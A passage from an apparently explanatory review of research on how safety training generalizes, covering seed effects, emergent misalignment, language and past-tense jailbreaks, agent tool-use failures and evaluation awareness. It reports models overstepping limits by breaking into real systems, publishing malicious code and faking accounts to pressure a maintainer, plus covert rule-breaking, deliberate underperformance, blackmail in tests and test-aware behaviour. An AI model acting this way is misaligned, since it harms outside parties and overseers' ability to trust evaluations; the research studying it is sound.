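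Chang and colleagues also varied the model size and the safety data. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million, and 0.171 at 1 billion, all with the same data recipe. When they replaced the safety data in supervised training with examples from five other public sources, the increase was 0.178, close to the 0.175 for the same base models with the original data.

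The researchers also got some evidence from outside the DataDecide collection by accident. To check their procedure, they tried to reproduce the Allen Institute's post-trained version of OLMo 2 1B, but started from different pretrained weights than the institute had used. Across 4,452 harmful prompts, the correlation between their model and the institute's was only 0.811 before noise correction, compared with 0.933 between two of the researchers' own post-training seeds. When they switched to the right weights, the correlation with the institute's model rose to 0.949.

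The experiment has important limits:

- **Size.** The largest models have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants. Repeating pretraining is expensive, and a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model in another study took about 15,000 hours of processor time.
- **What the seed changed.** The post-training seed set only the order of the examples. A developer who trains again might also change the data, the learning rate or the number of steps, and the new model could differ much more.
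- **No reinforcement learning.** Every model learned from the same fixed answers. In reinforcement learning a model trains on answers that it generates itself, so small early differences could change the later training data and grow.
- **Familiar kinds of prompt.** The safety data already included disguised harmful requests, some from the same project as one of the test sets. The experiment shows that models from one base fail alike on attacks of roughly this kind. They might still differ in a context that the training data lack entirely, such as model C's project files.

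### Equal after one stage, different after the next

The missing reinforcement learning stage matters partly because models that look the same can respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took one OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and continued training it in six branches. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the total so far, from a different source. One source was ordinary educational web text, and another was harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

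After this stage, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO with ordinary preference data that rewarded helpfulness, which reduced refusals in every branch. On average over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch, though the safety-text branch had not started any higher.

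Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When the researchers rewarded the two branches for finding greatest common divisors, both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and by 6.1 points in the safety-text branch.

Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders, and the branch trained on the safety text last kept far more of its refusals. This advantage shrank as the final portion became a smaller share of pretraining. It fell from about 9 points to about half a point when the same 500 million tokens came after 4 trillion, so a fully trained model would probably need a much larger final portion to show the effect.

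The safety-text branch was not clearly safer, because it also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged whether answers were harmful found at most a weak difference between the branches. The experiment also doesn't prove that the models were behaviorally equivalent after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers matched average scores, and Chang and colleagues found that models with similar averages can fail on different prompts. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might have revealed the difference before DPO did, but a developer who looked only at the usual scores would have treated the branches as interchangeable.

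### Fine-tuning that makes models less safe

The fine-tuning seed appears to matter more when the training damages safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless question-and-answer datasets. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

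Part of that range is noise from sampling the answers, and the range is the widest among many comparisons. It also describes how often models fail rather than which requests they fail on, so it does not conflict with the 0.984 correlation. Chang and colleagues also found that the later seed had some effect on the overall failure rate. Given Fraser and colleagues' result, a researcher who tests a new safeguard with one seed per method could mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

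Seeds can also affect whether emergent misalignment appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version.

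| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three did with only one seed, and the other seven with neither. The results differ less between seeds than these counts suggest, because in the three mixed cases the first seed also moved the model toward misalignment, but by too little to be statistically significant. Two seeds per model are too few to estimate how often a given model would become misaligned.

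In checkpoints from Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs, which lasted only about 40 steps, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Qwen3-235B could train for 24 steps with one seed before it became significantly misaligned, but for only 12 with the other, by which point it had learned about 75% of the task. If the start of misalignment varies this much between runs, a short run may end before misalignment appears with one seed and after it appears with another, even if both runs are heading toward the same solution.

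## How safety-trained models behave outside their training conditions

Most prompts in the retraining experiments were of kinds the safety data already covered. Researchers run shift studies to see how a trained model behaves further from that data. They take a set of harmful requests and change one feature that the safety data probably did not vary, such as the language, while keeping the meaning the same. Then they compare how often the model refuses each version. Of the three example models, only model A should keep refusing after every such change.

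A fall in refusals can be misleading. A model that handles a language badly may behave oddly on every request, so good studies also include harmless requests for comparison. A response that isn't a refusal may also give no real help. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent harmful chemistry requests to OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. A keyword search found refusals in only 46% of its answers, but judges rated fewer than 3% of the answers harmful.

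### Other languages and other tenses

In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues introduced mismatched generalization, an influential explanation of why refusals fail outside training conditions. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can learn to follow requests written in forms that it never learned to refuse. They distinguished this from competing objectives, where training to be helpful or to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe.

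Much of the early evidence came from testing models in different languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts that Yong and colleagues found that translating requests into less common languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and that Deng and colleagues found harmful answers were more likely in such languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later showed that putting a request in the past tense could also weaken refusals.

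The language gap has since narrowed sharply in the strongest models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test on 13 mostly recent models. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English and three other widely used languages, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was under half a percentage point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. A small gap doesn't mean a model is safe, since more than a fifth of the answers were unsafe even in the widely used languages.

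Changing the language of a request can also make responses less harmful. Lee, Maurya and colleagues built a second test that varies language and setting separately, so a request in Korean might refer to American institutions, or one in English to Korean institutions. Across 14 models, harm scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, on a scale of 100. Part of this difference depended on the jailbreak text around the requests. When the researchers removed that text, models with private weights still scored slightly lower in Korean, but open models scored higher.

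The remaining gap is usually modest in other tests, too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests across nine configurations that assigned different languages to different parts of the prompt.

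Models still give harmful answers more often when requests are phrased in the past tense. In Lee, Sriram and Erichson's tests, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer in three tries to 2% of the plain requests, but to 16% of the same requests in the past tense. For GPT-6-Luna, the newest model they tested, the figures were 4% and 16%. The tests used only 50 requests, so 2% is a single request and the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but all four models tested did worse in the past tense.

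### From conversation to action

Many models now work as agents that act through software tools. The model writes a tool call, a structured command such as a database query or a payment, and other software carries it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training and testing still concentrate on what models write in conversation. Moving a request from chat to tools is therefore a large shift from the training conditions, and it now happens in ordinary use.

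In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the parts of this shift by giving eight open models the same harmful requests, first in ordinary chat and then with features of an agent added one at a time. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, reply in words | Instruction to use the tools |
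|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Agent instructions alone made little difference. Making tools available lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the prompt asked for a reply in words. When the models were also told to use the tools, the total drop was between 15.5 and 84.4 points. A classifier judged the chat answers, while the researchers scored the tool conditions by checking for calls to the relevant functions. This difference in scoring might account for part of the drop when tools were made available, but it can't account for the further drop when models were told to use them, because both tool conditions were scored the same way.

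Gupta and colleagues took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often the same model, when given tools, responded to the matching request with an unsafe tool call. Across five open models, this happened for 10% to 52% of the refused requests. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted this share. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B each refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat, but with tools, Qwen made unsafe calls for 52% of those it had refused and Llama for 23%. The prompts also named specific tools whenever tools were available, so the wording changed along with the setting.

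A model can also look safe as an agent because it rarely uses tools. Command R7B had the lowest figure, 10%, but it made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same pattern in six leading models in February 2026. In tests designed to get the models to open confidential records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

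Some models refused in writing but still made the forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call. The test scored the final message after all the tool calls had finished, so a model that opened a patient's records and then declined to share them would count as one of these cases. Opening the records was still a violation, but a test that checked only the final message would have scored the run as safe.

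Lee, Sriram and Erichson compared the same commercial models with and without an agent harness, the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent. They used five harnesses for chemistry and biomedical research. They tested the 50 harmful chemistry requests both as plain requests and with an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewriting a request based on the model's answers. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

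| Model | Plain request, model alone | Plain request, range over five agents | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, range over five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

On plain requests, the gap between model and agent shrank with each version and had disappeared in GPT-6-Luna. The gap remained under the adaptive attack, and a developer who attacked only GPT-5.5 itself, without testing the agent, would have missed it. The researchers ran each adaptive attack only once, so small differences between those results mean little, but chance can't explain a rise from 2% to 60%.

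It is unclear which part of a harness is responsible. When Lee, Sriram and Erichson disabled the tools in one harness, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose slightly, from 56% to 60%. That seems to conflict with Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that models refuse less often when tools are available. However, Rodríguez and colleagues used different models and prompts, and a harness changes much besides the tools, including the instructions and the number of times it calls the model. The harness with the worst results on plain requests also cut GPT-5.2's score on a set of hard science questions from 62% to 28%, so it may have disrupted the model's behavior in general. Another harness raised that score to 76% and left harmful answers to plain requests at 2%.

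### Models that attacked real systems

Shift studies cover only the changes that researchers think of. In 2026, some of the most capable models failed in a situation nobody had planned to test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. All four occurred during exercises in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The released models' safeguards against hacking were switched off, as is usual in such tests.

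In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.

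Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. Anthropic's later experiments made that explanation less convincing. It reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited what the model saw. When the signs of a real network were stronger, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue the task.

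The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, observed similar behavior in its own test of Mythos 5, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but no one was harmed.

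In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but milder results in models from other companies.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four, though most of those transcripts probably involved no comparable opportunity. As with model C, tests of Mythos 5 before its release had not predicted the behavior. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

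### When a model suspects a test

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

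Models now commonly suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

To see why this matters, let $s$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be its failure rates with and without suspicion. The test measures

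$$s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_0.$$

Suppose that a model classifies 96% of evaluation prompts as likely tests ($s = 0.96$), never fails on those, and fails on 10% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is then $0.04 \times 0.10 = 0.4\%$. If it classifies only 10% of prompts in real use as likely tests, its failure rate there is $0.90 \times 0.10 = 9\%$, more than 20 times as high.

Running more tests tightens the bound on $p_0$ only slowly. The model would suspect nothing in about 40 of 1,000 runs. If none of the 1,000 failed and suspicion made no difference, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. If suspicion did matter, only those 40 runs would count, and the upper bound on $p_0$ would be about 7%. If the model suspected every test, no number of runs would limit $p_0$, which is the situation in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

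All of this depends on how much suspicion changes behavior, since a model that considers that it might be in a test may still act as it otherwise would. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses what Anthropic has published about this. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no information on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

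A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check, which would make a good result too optimistic. It might also behave worse because nothing seems to be at stake, in which case a bad result could be too pessimistic. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence anyway. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

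### Telling the explanations apart

A model can fail outside its training conditions for several reasons, and the failure alone is not enough to identify which one applies. The training data may have left the rule underspecified. The model may lack some ability in the new setting, such as recognizing harm in a language it reads poorly. Two objectives may conflict in that setting, such as finishing a task and avoiding harm. Or the data may have taught the wrong rule, as they did for the skin lesion classifier. These explanations predict different results when researchers intervene.

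| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Underspecified rule | New seeds give different behavior in the new setting, and examples from that setting fix the failure at little cost elsewhere |
| Missing ability | The model can't identify the harm even when asked, or does badly on harmless tasks in the same setting |
| Conflicting objectives | The model identifies the harm, and failures become more common as pressure to finish the task grows |
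| Wrong rule in the data | The bad behavior earned a better training score, and it recurs with every seed until the data change |

An inability to recognize harm is at most part of the reason safety-trained models refuse fewer harmful requests in less common languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three older open models, which refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages and 43.9% in less common ones. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the widely used languages. The same pattern also separated them well in most of the less common languages, including many where the model usually complied. But the signal was weaker in the less common languages, and artificially strengthening it restored many refusals.

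Wider language coverage probably helped newer models. More pretraining text in a language could have improved their recognition of harm, and more safety examples could have tied that recognition to refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* calls for experiments that vary these two kinds of data separately.

A missing ability explains agents' failures to refuse even less well. When tools were available, Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect a request's harmfulness from their models' internal activity, but the signal had to be considerably stronger than without tools before the models refused. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not refuse any harmful tasks as agents. When the researchers added an explicit safety-reasoning step and made refusal one of the available actions, both models refused over 90% of the harmful tasks while still completing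 nearly all the harmless ones.

With a reminder about authorization and privacy, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, up from 31%. This fits conflicting objectives better than an underspecified rule, but the reminder also makes the prompt look more like the safety data, so an underspecified rule could produce the same improvement. A cleaner test increases the pressure to act without mentioning safety. Encouragement to use tools made five of Cartagena and Teixeira's six models less safe, but in Gupta and colleagues' tests it clearly widened the safety gap between chat and tool use in only two of five models.

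None of these agent studies retrained a model with new seeds, so their evidence on underspecification is indirect. All eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, from five families, refused less often when they had tools. A failure shared across developers is evidence against underspecification, though weaker than one shared by every seed, because developers' data and methods differ. The shared failure could come from training data in which almost every example with tools rewards using them, or from a bias in pretrained networks that leads training to the same incomplete rule each time. Adding examples of refusals in tool settings might fix the failure in either case, so success would not by itself identify the cause. Researchers would also have to check whether complying had earned a better score in the original training.

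Anthropic ran this kind of check on Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common during training, which is evidence against training having directly rewarded them. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced the bias on a separate test. This would be expected if the earlier data had not determined whether the model would reason this way, but the extra training could also have changed how the model weighed finishing the task against avoiding harm. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Other companies' models show similar behavior, so an unlucky random seed is an unlikely explanation.

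## Safety training that generalizes beyond its data

A model that fails in a new setting may still be much safer there than it would have been without safety training. Researchers measure the difference by training two models that differ only in their safety data and comparing them on tests unlike that data. Several recent experiments of this kind found broad improvements. They are the best evidence that training tends toward something like model A.

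### Rewarding fifteen traits

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published the largest of these experiments, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits they wanted a model to have, such as truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make the lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter, which means updating their firmware while most of them are working. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In this case, the answer had to choose the least risky workable plan and state the remaining risk.

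The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. The baseline model had the same starting point and the same compute, but trained only on the ordinary mixture.

On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded those traits. Results from 53 evaluations built independently of the training data are more informative. These evaluations covered subjects such as deception, cheating on programming tasks, harmful requests and medical advice. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

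The conversations alone did not produce these gains. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

A model could also raise its scores by refusing more. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. The researchers then compared the two models on prompts that both answered. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average, but seven of the 20 directly test the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.061 and several gains were close to zero, so extra refusals probably explain part of the improvement outside the trained traits.

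### From health to programming

The training data covers 12 domains, so some of the 53 evaluations may overlap with it. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore ran a narrower experiment, in which the special 5% consisted entirely of health conversations and the other 95% was the same as the baseline's. They then tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

| Training | Evaluations | Improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Average gain (points) |
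|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 53 independent evaluations | 44 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Health only | 19 non-health evaluations | 17 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 |

This is the cleanest test of transfer, because the training and the tests differ in both subject and type of failure. The model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the added data contained only conversations about health. Learning only which phrases call for caution in medical conversations, as model B might, would not explain this improvement. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations in its special 5% still improved on health evaluations.

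The gains were smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use privacy-protected data from real ChatGPT-style traffic. The model trained on all 12 domains improved on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. This gap could arise if the model behaves better on inputs that look like tests, but the realistic evaluations may also have left less room for improvement. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so retraining with a new seed could change some individual results.

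Transfer also occurs in a much smaller model. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, and which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned each copy on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples, which were all requests for help with either harassment or illegal acts, but not both. Even the least successful of the eight resulting models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test.

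The safe answers in each dataset followed one of four written constitutions. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; Kantian ethics, which starts from duties; and virtue ethics. Under the fourth, the model was to serve humans and accept their authority. On a 360-item questionnaire, models trained on the three theories tended to endorse statements typical of their own theory, even when their safety examples came from only one category. Models trained on the fourth constitution showed this pattern less clearly. These results fit the persona selection model, since refusing harmful requests would not by itself teach a model to agree with consequentialists about rules.

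Performance on familiar kinds of request poorly predicted which constitution would transfer best. The virtue-based model was the safest when training used safety examples from every category, but the consequentialist model was the safest when it used only harassment examples. The experiment covered just two training categories. Its general safety test contains only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless requests the models had begun to refuse.

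### Attempts to undo the training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to make their model behave badly after training by starting some conversations with a prompt telling it to act as a bad medical adviser. Across five health evaluations, the prompt lowered the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not become less responsive to prompts in general.

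They then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, a kind of training known to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without trait training | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
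| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice from the same harmful examples, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the trait-trained model. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model's behavior harder to change, whether or not it rewards beneficial traits.

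### One trait or several?

Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a general trait, something like good character, that training might strengthen to produce such broad gains. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If one trait determined most of the scores, models that ranked high on one evaluation should usually rank high on the others. The average correlation between pairs of evaluations was only 0.107, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance, since randomly shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029.

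In the simplest case, a general trait affects every evaluation equally and nothing else connects them. The correlation between any two evaluations then equals the share of variance that the trait explains in each. An average correlation of 0.107 would mean that the trait explains about 11% of the variance between models on a typical evaluation. The rest would come from noise or from habits and abilities that matter only for that evaluation. Part of the 11% may reflect general ability, because the average correlation fell to 0.063 when the researchers statistically removed the effect of capability.

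The real pattern is less even than this. Some groups of evaluations correlate strongly with one another, and the largest single component explains 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. The sample is also narrow, with thirteen models from one company. If these models all have similar amounts of some general trait, correlations across them will understate its importance.

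Weak correlations are compatible with the training results because they describe how existing models differ, while the experiment changed what training rewarded. Rewarding 15 traits could raise many scores by strengthening several separate habits, each of which carries over to new subjects. A model might learn honesty from health conversations and then deceive less when programming, without becoming any less willing to sabotage a rival system. Good results on honesty tests are therefore not strong evidence about sabotage.

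In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this better (correlation of up to 0.45). Safety training on one value may therefore affect others in ways that a developer would not guess from reading the values. The paper cites a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

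Their test forces a choice between two values in every scenario, so favoring one means going against the other. It can show which values rise or fall together, but not whether a model has improved overall.

### Training against scheming

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to reduce scheming. Because it is hard to observe directly, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through a written safety specification before it acts. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

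Training removed about 97% of covert actions in unfamiliar tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they decreased it. They could not rule out that greater awareness caused part of the improvement, in which case training would reduce covert actions less in real use than in the tests.

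Jagadeesh and colleagues ran their trait-trained model on tests from this work. Misbehavior fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on the anti-scheming tests and from 91.3% to 67.8% on tests of deceptive tool use, though the trait training had not specifically rewarded good behavior with tools. However, on anti-scheming prompts that neither model refused, the baseline scored 0.549 and the trait-trained model scored 0.551, so the improvement on the anti-scheming tests may come largely from extra refusals.

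### Two models with the same test score

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe two ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop.

One dataset consisted of near-copies of the tests, in which the assistant behaves well and explains its ethical reasons. Training on about 85 million tokens of this data reduced misbehavior on the tests from 22% to about 1%. In the other dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data also reduced misbehavior to about 1%.

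A developer who looked only at these tests would have considered the two models equally safe, but the model trained on advice behaved better in a separate automated audit of many other situations. Training on the near-copies had largely fixed the behavior that the tests measured, without a comparable improvement elsewhere. The advice-trained model was therefore safer in general than the other, which looked safe mainly in situations close to its training data, although here the researchers produced the difference by changing the data.

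The content of the advice mattered as much as the choice of situations. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, the resulting model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

They also found a simple way to widen the training distribution. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those chats substantially reduced misbehavior in agent tests, even though the tools were no use for the user's request. This supports the idea that missing tool contexts in the training data cause some of the failures seen when chat models are used as agents.

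### The same fine-tuning data, different models

If researchers keep the fine-tuning data fixed and change only what the model learned beforehand, any difference in the result must come from that earlier learning. Several recent experiments do this through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a base model is trained on additional documents. In model spec midtraining, the documents discuss the written specification the developer wants the model to follow.

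In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules based on egalitarian principles, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximizing profit always lead to the same choice of crew.

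Finally, they tested the models on cases where following the charter and pursuing profit would mean choosing different crews. The table shows how often each model followed the motivation in its documents.

| Documents in midtraining | All fine-tuning examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favor the other motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The middle column is direct evidence that the fine-tuning data alone do not determine the outcome. Both models were trained on the same examples, all of which fit both motivations equally well, yet the models usually made opposite choices when the motivations conflicted. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents changed the prior odds of the two motivations, and the ambiguous examples did not shift those odds further.

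The last column shows how fragile this influence is. The researchers replaced only 164 examples, but only these gave evidence about which motivation was right. If each were ten times as likely under one motivation as under the other, together they would favor that motivation by $10^{164}$ to 1, enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior. A small amount of well-chosen data can therefore correct a bad starting point, as the profit row suggests, but a few mistakes in a real training set can also undo a good one. Actual training was less decisive than the formula, since the profit model still chose profit 46% of the time.

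Asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change. After the conflicting examples, the charter-trained model usually chose profit, but it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as it did without them.

Midtraining only partly filled gaps in the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time after midtraining on documents about the whole charter, and 19% of the time without those documents. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents also had much less influence when the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They used one seed in most conditions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

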